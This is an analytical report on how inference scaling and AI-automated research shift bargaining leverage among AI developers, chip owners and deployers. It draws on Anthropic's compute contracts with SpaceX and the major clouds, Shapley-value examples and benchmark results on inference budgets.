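# How Inference Compute and Automated AI Research Shift Leverage Among AI Developers, Compute Owners and Deployers

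## Developers, compute owners and deployers

Three kinds of organisation control advanced artificial intelligence. A *developer*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains the most capable models, called frontier models, and holds the resulting files. A *compute owner* owns computing power ("compute"), in the form of AI chips and the data centres they run in, and either uses it or rents it out. A *deployer*, such as a business or government, uses someone else's model in its own products or operations. For example, a bank might build a customer-service assistant on an OpenAI model.

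Developers, compute owners and deployers need one another. A model is useless without chips to run it on, a data centre earns nothing while idle, and a deployer with neither a model nor chips has to buy access to both. Two technical changes are now changing their relative leverage. Models do better work when operators use more computing power on each task, which raises the value of chips. AI systems also do a growing share of AI research, which could raise the value of already having the best model.

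### One company, several roles

Developing models, owning compute and deploying AI are activities, and a large company such as Google can do all three at once. Its laboratory, Google DeepMind, develops the Gemini models. Google also owns more AI chips than any other firm in the world, and it runs AI in its search engine and in the systems that choose advertisements. It is a deployer in the strict sense too, because it buys from a competitor. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, citing the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, that Google, Amazon and Microsoft all use Anthropic's models while also renting chips to Anthropic, investing in it and competing with it.

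Amazon and Microsoft are primarily compute owners. Both have their own laboratories, but in its public database *AI Chip Owners*, the research institute Epoch AI considers them much less advanced than those at Google and Meta. Meta develops models and owns a large number of chips, but it has no cloud business renting computing power to outsiders. SpaceX entered the industry by acquiring the developer xAI and its data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. It has since begun renting part of that capacity to Anthropic and Google.

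OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the AI chip rental company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. Anthropic wants to depend less on its competitors and has started a programme called Anthropic Direct, which is mostly another way of renting. Partner companies will find the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, and Forlini puts Anthropic's rent at $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic also planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026, so it may soon own more of its hardware.

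### What a developer holds

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called *weights* or parameters, that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, the developer's software feeds the model vast amounts of text and other data, measures the error in its predictions, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Later rounds of training reward the model for completing tasks well. Training is expensive, but anyone who obtains the file can copy it at almost no cost and run the copy on their own chips, if they have enough of them.

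Control of a model therefore depends on who holds the file containing its weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access instead. A deployer sends requests over the internet to a data centre running the model and gets answers without receiving the weights. A developer that sells access this way can raise its price, refuse a customer or withdraw the model.

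An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone may download. Its developer gives up those powers permanently. A deployer then needs compute, which the big cloud companies will rent out with the model already installed. GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is a recent open-weight model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an offline test in which GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, with no human input. If a criminal did the same on rented chips, Z.ai could not take the model back.

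### What the chips do

Developers use compute for three broad purposes. The best known is the final training run, which produces the weights of a model that the developer means to use or sell. The second is the experiments that precede this run, which use *experimental compute*. Researchers test ideas on small models, discard most of them, and try the rest at larger scale. The third is *inference*, which means running a model after training. Developers use *inference compute* to answer customers' requests, but also for their own work, such as having a model write code for their engineers or generate training material for the next model.

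Final training runs use a smaller share of compute than their prominence suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which covers both experiments and training. In 2024, R&D had the larger share, and most of it went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. If most R&D compute also went to research and experiments in 2025, final training runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's total.

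The even split is only approximate because the two categories overlap. When a model writes code for OpenAI's researchers, its computation is technically inference, but the work would ordinarily be called research. Such use is no longer marginal. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding "soaring". As AI does more research, the division between "research" and "inference" becomes a less useful guide to what a company is using its chips for.

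A developer can also move much of its capacity from one use to another. Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns work to chips across several cloud companies and four makes of chip. Chips that are serving customers are unavailable for experiments, but revenue from customers pays for the experiments. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or a little over two dollars of revenue for every dollar spent on compute.

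Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated from forecast memory chip shipments that two years' production of AI hardware could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running on the most capable models of the day. An agent here is a model that carries out a multi-step task by itself. Slow data centre construction could delay this.

### Counting chips

AI chips differ considerably in computing power, so fleets are usually measured in *H100-equivalents* rather than by number of chips. The unit is named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. A fleet's size in H100-equivalents is the number of chips multiplied by the ratio of each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second to the H100's. 8-bit arithmetic is a fast, low-precision kind common in AI. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second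 as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

H100-equivalents are calculated from chips' specifications on paper, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that real performance can differ from them. The difference is large for inference. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. A count in H100-equivalents is therefore a fair guide to who has more chips at a given date, but a poor guide to how fast the amount of AI work those chips can do is growing.

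Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Fewer were running, because chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number in operation at about 16 million if the delay is three months and about 12 million if it is six.

### Owning and using

Five American companies known as hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rented abroad.

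The ranking by compute used looks quite different. In September 2026, Epoch AI published new estimates of the compute that five leading developers were using in December 2025, refining its more tentative estimates from May. The table compares the new estimates with what each company owned.

| Developer | Compute in use, Dec 2025 (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% range | Compute the company owned |
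|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Very little |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google: about 5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Very little |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta: about 2.3 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Most of what it used |

OpenAI owned almost no compute but was probably using slightly more than Google DeepMind, whose parent company owned the most. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that pay for Gemini, and DeepMind shares the rest with advertising, recommendations and other internal work. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind used somewhat less than half of Google's total. The September median implies a lower share, about 40% of the roughly 4 million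 H100-equivalents that Google is likely to have had running (the 5 million in the table counts chips delivered), but the range for DeepMind is wide enough to include a share above half. Meta similarly divides its chips between its AI laboratory and the systems that rank posts and advertisements on Instagram.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million in operation, so the leading developers together were probably using less than half of the world's AI compute. This depends on the guess about installation times. If chips take six months to come into service and only 12 million were running, the developers' share was just over half. The remainder went to smaller developers, running open-weight models, and AI other than language models, used for recommendations, image and video generation, biology and robotics.

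OpenAI's figure is the most reliable because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents (1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025). That capacity could be converted into computing power fairly directly if the mix of chips were known, but the mix is partly assumed. The evidence for Anthropic includes an internal memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts.

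The estimates of OpenAI's compute leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Including them might raise OpenAI's total by about a quarter. OpenAI receives a share of the revenue from these chips but does not operate them, so whether to count them depends on whether the estimate is meant to measure who earns from the compute or who can switch it off.

All these figures are a year old, and the industry has kept growing fast. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

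### Two forecasts

People who follow the industry disagree about whether developers, compute owners or deployers will have the most leverage. Some expect the advantage to go to whoever owns the most compute, because what AI can do increasingly depends on the chips available to run it. Others expect it to go to the developer whose model improves itself fastest, because better AI does better AI research, which widens that developer's lead.

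There is some evidence today that demand for inference may strengthen compute owners and that automated AI research may strengthen developers. Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, which favors anyone with chips to rent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's prospectus as a business plan built on "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The same companies could also gain both advantages. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, reports the view that Anthropic and OpenAI will soon control most usable compute because they earn more from each chip and can outbid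 everyone else. They would rent most of that compute, however, and how much control renting gives them is disputed.

The answer matters because it indicates who could gain outsized power over other companies and perhaps over governments. If that power depends on chips, the candidates are mostly the five companies that already own 71% of them, whose data centres are enormous, slow to build and hard to hide. If it depends on self-improvement, the candidate may be a single developer working in rented buildings, and within that developer very few people. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for a company formed by its seven co-founders to hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. A trust whose members have no financial stake will choose most of the board, but on Mowshowitz's reading the founders and employees together can overrule it.

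## What leverage means, tested on contracts between AI companies

*Leverage* is an actor's ability to change another's conduct because withdrawing what it supplies would harm the other more than itself. Suppose a compute owner could end a developer's lease and find a new tenant within days, while the developer would be short of chips for a year. The owner could then ask for higher rent, earlier payment or a say in how the developer uses the chips. If the rent were the same but the developer could replace the chips within days and the data centre would stand empty for a year, the developer could make demands instead.

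The cost of a break to each side depends on its monthly loss and how many months it needs to find a replacement. A developer that would lose $200 million of profit a month without a data centre, and would need six months to replace it, stands to lose $1.2 billion. An owner that would lose $150 million of rent a month, but could relet the building in two months, stands to lose $300 million. Economists call whatever a party could get without the deal its *outside option*, and here the owner's is much better. Reserves also matter, because a company with two years' cash can survive a stoppage that would bankrupt one with two months' cash, even if both lose money at the same rate.

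A large share of the profit is weak evidence of leverage. A supplier may earn a wide margin because it signed its contract during a shortage, and still be easy to replace when the contract ends. Owning the most chips is weak evidence too. Constantin (2026) noted in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* that Google owns more AI chips than any other company, but is so short of capacity that it agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns far fewer, $920 million a month for more.

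Leverage is *decisive* when the other side cannot escape it soon enough by switching supplier, building its own supply or waiting. How soon it must escape depends on the stakes. A bank can probably wait a year for a better customer-service assistant, but a developer cannot wait that long for chips when its rivals release better models every few months.

### A bargaining example

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture according to what each party adds. The method treats the parties as joining one at a time and credits each with the value it adds to the group already there. A party's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of joining.

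If one developer and one compute owner can make 100 together and nothing apart, whoever joins second adds 100. Each is second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets 50.

If there is a second owner whose chips are just as good, the total is still 100, because the developer needs only one of them. The three parties can join in six orders. The developer adds nothing in the two orders where it comes first and 100 in the other four, so it averages 66.7. An owner adds 100 only when it joins after the developer and before the other owner. That happens in one order out of six, so each owner gets 16.7. If the newcomer is a second developer instead, the same arithmetic gives 66.7 to the single owner and 16.7 to each developer.

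| Parties | Each developer gets | Each owner gets |
|---|---|---|
| One developer, one owner | 50 | 50 |
| One developer, two interchangeable owners | 66.7 | 16.7 |
| Two interchangeable developers, one owner | 16.7 | 66.7 |
| One developer, nine interchangeable owners | 90 | 1.1 |
| One developer, two owners, and the work needs both | 33.3 | 33.3 |

The larger share goes to whichever side is scarcer, whether it supplies the model or the chips. The bottom row shows that having several suppliers doesn't necessarily give a buyer leverage. Anthropic rents from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, but if chips are so short that it needs everything all four can deliver, none can replace another, and each can do it real damage by leaving.

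Owners also have a reason to act together. Two interchangeable owners get 33.3 between them when they join separately, but 50 if they merge or bargain as one.

Real bargaining can be harsher than this example suggests. If two owners compete to rent to one developer, they may keep undercutting each other until the developer keeps nearly all of the 100. The example also leaves out time. A developer with nine possible suppliers is still in trouble if it has a week to move and moving takes a year. We have to look at actual contracts to see how much time matters.

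### SpaceX and Anthropic

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in two data centres, Colossus and Colossus II. Willison (2026) quotes the terms from SpaceX's prospectus, under which either party could leave on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the full value in its headline, but *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, put the firm commitment at about $3.8 billion, or three months' rent. SpaceX also trains Grok, which competes with Anthropic's Claude, so Anthropic was renting from a rival that could take the chips back at short notice.

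SpaceX presented itself as the side that could easily walk away. American securities rules require a company to publish any contract on which its business substantially depends, and at the end of May the regulator's staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered publishing this one. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX replied that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or that it could use the capacity for its own models. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had written a few days earlier that SpaceX had asked for the short term.

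SpaceX had an obvious reason to argue this, since admitting dependence would have meant publishing the contract. The weaker part of its argument was probably its claim about using the chips itself. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that SpaceX had run into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Its realistic outside option was another tenant, which was a good option during a chip shortage.

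By October the two companies had enlarged the deal. Anthropic now expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December, and up to $120.5 billion in total over terms that run into 2029. Either side can still end an agreement with 90 days' notice, but neither can give that notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other, so no exit can take effect before about April 2027.

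Ending the contract would affect both SpaceX and Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors cite a Bloomberg report that Anthropic is the unnamed customer behind 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or about $5.0 billion. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google together provide more than half of SpaceX's income. If Bloomberg is right, SpaceX received about half of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure that quarter.

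Anthropic paid a premium for this arrangement, which gave it capacity quickly and the right to leave. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company attributing its loss to $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts, and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. The $5.0 billion is almost exactly what SpaceX received from its largest customer, so SpaceX probably supplied most of this compute.

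In November Anthropic seemed ready to use that right. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁* (2026) that Anthropic executives told analysts the lease would not run past the middle of 2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would happily take the capacity back. A few days later he said Anthropic had told him it would very likely rent much more. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) reports that he suggested another 10 gigawatts. These statements are poor evidence of what either company will do, because both sides were negotiating when they made them.

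The chips themselves are better evidence. The research firm SemiAnalysis told its clients that Anthropic was not renewing its lease on about 50,000 Nvidia H200s, an older chip. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that SpaceX was offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 per chip per hour, 23% below the going rate. At that price the whole batch would earn about $180 million a month, roughly $55 million less than at the going rate, a loss SpaceX can easily absorb. But reletting everything Anthropic rents would mean finding tenants for roughly 17 times as much capacity, measured by rent, and SpaceX might have to cut its prices much further.

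Anthropic also faces a risk. If SpaceX gave notice, Anthropic would have 90 days to replace a large part of its computing power, which is far too little time to build a data centre. It would need to find spare capacity at another supplier, and the availability of that capacity depends on the market. In May, chips were scarce, which favoured SpaceX. By late November, SpaceX was lowering its asking prices for small clusters and Anthropic was handing chips back. Leverage had shifted towards Anthropic because the outside options had changed, although the notice period was still 90 days. Neither company's leverage looks decisive, unless a new shortage leaves Anthropic without another supplier.

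### Google's limits on Meta

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google had limited Meta's use of its Gemini models because it could not supply as much capacity as Meta wanted. Constantin notes that Google had restricted several customers, but Meta was hit particularly hard. Meta had been using Gemini to remove harmful content and scams, after finding that Gemini did this better than its own Llama models. Meta responded by telling staff to use fewer tokens and by moving more work to Muse Spark, its own newer model.

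Google could cut Meta's supply and lose little at first, because demand already exceeded what it could serve, while the cut hurt Meta immediately. Google therefore had leverage by the test of who loses more, although it apparently asked Meta for nothing and was only short of chips. The restriction still changed Meta's conduct by giving it another reason to rely on its own model.

The leverage was also short-lived. Meta has an AI laboratory and a very large stock of chips, so it could build its own alternative, which few deployers can do. An ordinary business would have had to switch to another developer, which might have been rationing its customers too. Google also had a commercial reason not to push Meta very far. *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, describes Meta as a large customer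 for Google's cloud and TPU chips.

### Anthropic's commitments to the clouds

Anthropic has given up most of its freedom to leave its three big cloud suppliers. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the terms in Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus. Anthropic must spend minimum amounts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it generally has to pay the difference. It can end an agreement only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach, though it can also cancel parts of the Microsoft deal for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

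An amended filing on 2 November gave the minimums as $121.3 billion for Google until July 2033, $110.0 billion for Amazon until April 2036 and $44.9 billion for Microsoft until June 2033. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the total at $276.2 billion, or about $34 billion a year if Anthropic spread each minimum evenly over its contract.

Other writers give much larger totals. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives two, and Forlini and Mowshowitz give one each. The highest is in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The totals differ because they include different things.

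| Total | What it counts | How firm it is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, as of 2 November | Anthropic owes it whether or not it uses the capacity | Sean |
| $389.9 billion | The same three minimums as of October, when Google's was $114.5 billion, plus up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX | Either side can cancel the SpaceX part from early 2027 | Kahn |
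| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of agreements starting in 2026 and 2027, plus $125–150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 | The later capacity is an estimate that depends on deliveries and prices | Forlini |
| Up to $750 billion | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus deals to lease chips | Mixed | Kahn |
| About $800 billion | A rounded estimate of all compute commitments, from October | Mixed | Mowshowitz |
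| $900.9 billion | All purchase and lease obligations to 2045, mostly for compute, as of 10 November | Mixed; some is payable even if capacity goes unused | EconoTimes |

The smallest total is the most useful for judging leverage, because it is the part Anthropic cannot reduce by using less compute. The larger totals better indicate how much capacity the company expects to need.

Anthropic could not leave its cloud suppliers before the 2030s without paying most of what it had promised, so threatening to move existing business gives it almost no leverage. It can still choose where to place new business. The suppliers have more freedom, and Anthropic warns investors that they could "prioritize their own compute needs", since all three have their own AI products. But a supplier that delays delivery also delays its own income, because Anthropic pays only as it receives the capacity. That income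 is considerable for Amazon, since Anthropic's minimum commitment is, by Sean's calculation, about 19% of all the business that Amazon's cloud customers have signed for and not yet received.

Commitments like these become dangerous if revenue falls, which could happen quickly because most of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice. According to EconoTimes, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. At the end of September it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and had another $14.8 billion of credit available, against $70.7 billion of obligations due over the following year. Even a sharp fall in revenue would therefore not immediately stop it from paying its suppliers.

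In the longer run, Anthropic can rely less on the big clouds through Anthropic Direct, its programme for data centres outside them, but it will need other companies' money and chips for this too. Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, has offered up to $42 billion to cover chip rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the interest is added to the debt instead of falling due in cash. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes how Broadcom and Google also support sites that use TPUs by agreeing to bear part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. Google gains whenever Anthropic uses more TPUs, including in buildings that Google does not run. Anthropic Direct may well reduce Anthropic's dependence on Google's data centres while leaving it dependent on Google's chips.

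### How clouds share the revenue from resale

A cloud company can also distribute other developers' models. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers models from many developers through a service called Bedrock. When a Bedrock customer uses Claude, AWS runs the model and bills the customer, but Anthropic is the legal seller and records the full price as its own revenue. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues understand that AWS receives a flat fee for the computing power and a share of the revenue, with further terms that apply when sales pass certain levels. If the cloud company owns the model, as Google owns Gemini, it keeps all the revenue and bears all the costs.

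Both sides accept some risk in exchange for more profit or flexibility. Anthropic reaches AWS's customers and gets capacity without a long lease, but pays more for that capacity. AWS has no guarantee that the chips will stay busy, but if they do, it earns much more than it would from plain rental. SemiAnalysis estimated that AWS made an operating margin of about 55% on its Claude business in early 2026.

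Anthropic has leverage over AWS, though a 55% margin might suggest that AWS is in the stronger position. The same analysts estimate that at least 80–90% of Bedrock's customers use Anthropic's models, so Bedrock would lose most of its appeal if Anthropic withdrew Claude. If AWS dropped Claude, Anthropic would have to win back customers who like having their AI on the same bill and under the same security arrangements as everything else, though many of them could buy Claude directly or from Google or Microsoft. The loss to Anthropic could still be serious, because cloud marketplaces of all kinds brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

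Each side has been improving its outside options. By May 2026 AWS had begun selling OpenAI's models, which gave it a second leading developer, as in the third row of the Shapley table. Around the same time Microsoft began selling Claude, which gave Anthropic another outlet. No single cloud could yet offer OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models together, so a customer that wanted all three had to deal with more than one company.

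### Suppliers that own shares

Google, Amazon and Microsoft all own part of Anthropic, which gives them a reason to treat it well that an ordinary compute supplier lacks. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Amazon once recorded a gain of $12.3 billion in a single quarter, mostly from its Anthropic stock. It also calculates that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in one year went to Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI as well. A supplier that cut off a developer it partly owns would lose a very large customer and damage its own investment.

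The effect of the shares depends on the size of the stake. Suppose that cutting off a developer would bring a competing supplier $10 billion of extra AI business, after subtracting lost rent, and would reduce the developer's value by $40 billion. A supplier with a 12% stake would lose $4.8 billion on its shares, leaving a net gain of $5.2 billion. It would lose money overall only if its stake exceeded 25%. Anthropic's agreements limit Amazon to 12% and Google to 14.99%, although each investor can waive its own limit. Stakes of that size make hostile conduct less attractive, but a supplier with enough to gain would still go ahead.

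The shares give these suppliers little formal control. Most holders of Anthropic's non-voting Class N stock are its strategic business partners. The terms of their financing may matter more. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more in $5 billion instalments as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity under their agreements, which gives Anthropic a reason to use Amazon's data centres more. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older loans, and when they fall due it can recover them by withholding money it owes Anthropic. Google has offered up to $20 billion, some of which it can defer if Anthropic misses revenue targets. A young developer with little cash might have to accept almost any request from an investor with that power, but Anthropic had more than $120 billion in hand at the end of September and, as of June, had not drawn on Google's offer.

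## How inference compute turns chips into capability

Developers sign such large contracts for compute partly because a model does better work when it gets more compute for each task, an effect researchers call *inference scaling*. Extra chips therefore let a developer serve more customers, and also give some of them better answers or solve problems the model would otherwise get wrong.

### Ways to spend more compute on a task

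A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic. A model that answers immediately has to get everything right on its first attempt. A reasoning model first writes intermediate steps, often totaling thousands of tokens, in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Developers teach models to do this through reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training based on rewards.

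Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, told 80,000 Hours that training is like sending an employee through school and university, while additional inference is like giving that employee 1,000 minutes to write a report instead of 10. Agents extend this process because they can act between bouts of reasoning, for example by running a program and reading the error message. A single agent task can take hundreds of calls to the model, according to Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*.

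A developer can also run the same model many times and keep the best result. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, fifty attempts give a 92% chance that at least one is right (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), and a hundred give 99%. But the developer also needs a way to identify a correct answer. A computer can test whether a program works or whether each step of a proof follows. Without such a test, picking one of the fifty answers at random gives only a 5% chance of success. Real attempts also share the model's weaknesses, so fifty of them are less likely to include a correct answer than the formula implies.

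Extra attempts help more when they are used selectively. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) tested agents that carry out tasks on websites. Generating several candidate actions at every step improved results only inconsistently. Using the extra compute only when the candidates disagreed worked better.

Finally, many agents can work on one problem together. In September 2026 OpenAI used this approach to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time, settling a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026) reports that the run used 10,000 agents for 88 hours, or about a century of continuous work for one agent. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a version of the proof for Lean, a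 program that checks proofs mechanically.

It is hard to know how much of this success came from the number of agents. OpenAI also used an unreleased model, and 100 agents might have found the same proof more slowly. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that extra agents mostly make the work faster. He finds that on harder problems the gains from adding agents shrink very quickly and may stop, although he would like more experimental data than exists today.

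### Where the gains are large and where they flatten

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute measured how scores changed with inference spending for six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The researchers allowed far more tokens than testers usually do and let the models submit answers repeatedly. The budgets grew by very different amounts, so the last column of the table divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

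| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | About 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | About 1 |
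| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

HealthBench scores barely rose with 625 times as many tokens. TerminalBench scores rose only slightly more, but the token budget there grew by less than 50%. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, so the estimate of 9 points per tenfold increase may be about right, although it is extrapolated from a narrow range. SWE-Bench Pro scores rose very little on average, even though a computer can check the answers. Some models had levelled off by 30 million tokens, while others were still improving. Extra tokens can add little even on a checkable task if the model has already solved all the problems within its reach.

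The averages hide large differences between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues also scored generously, giving credit for any correct submission even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9 points when it was not. A business with a new question usually has nobody to tell the model that its answer is wrong, so it should expect a gain closer to 9 points.

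Much longer runs can still improve results. In the institute's tests on 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that they kept improving, but at a decreasing rate. The study compared one long run with many separate attempts, using the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. If one side makes ten attempts and the other makes one of the same average quality, the best of the eleven is ten times as likely to come from the first side. Using ten times as much compute for fresh attempts is therefore worth exactly 400 points, provided someone can pick out the best. At the largest budgets, every system gained less than that from continuing its existing run, so starting again would have been a better use of the chips.

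Results were worse in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), an earlier test of five models in four domains. Most improved at first and then levelled off or declined, and a few declined from the start.

Better models make better use of a large inference budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off early as the budget grew, while the later ones generally kept improving. In a more recent comparison on the analog circuit layout benchmark *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. GLM-5.3's tokens may be cheaper, but using three times as many did not make up for the weaker model. Chips and good weights each make the other more valuable, at least on tasks like these.

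### How much recent progress came from inference

Ord tried to separate two effects of RL in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). RL improves a model's answers at a given length, and it teaches the model to make use of much longer answers. Ord compared Anthropic's reasoning model Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier version of Sonnet that he assumed was its starting point. He plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it used, then measured how far below that line the earlier model fell. He counted this gap as the gain from RL at equal length and attributed the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

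| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the extra 28 points took up to 30 times as many tokens. In a second paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated that matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take about 10,000 times more RL compute. The estimate comes largely from a chart OpenAI published with o1. In that chart, a hundredfold increase in inference raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. RL produced roughly half the gain per tenfold increase in compute, so matching two tenfold increases in inference would take four in RL.

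Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL's benefits come largely through longer outputs, but disputes how long the cost lasts. OpenAI removed the numbers from the chart's compute axes, and RL methods have probably improved since o1. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability also falls quickly. A score of about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025, and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, but the total cost fell by about two-thirds.

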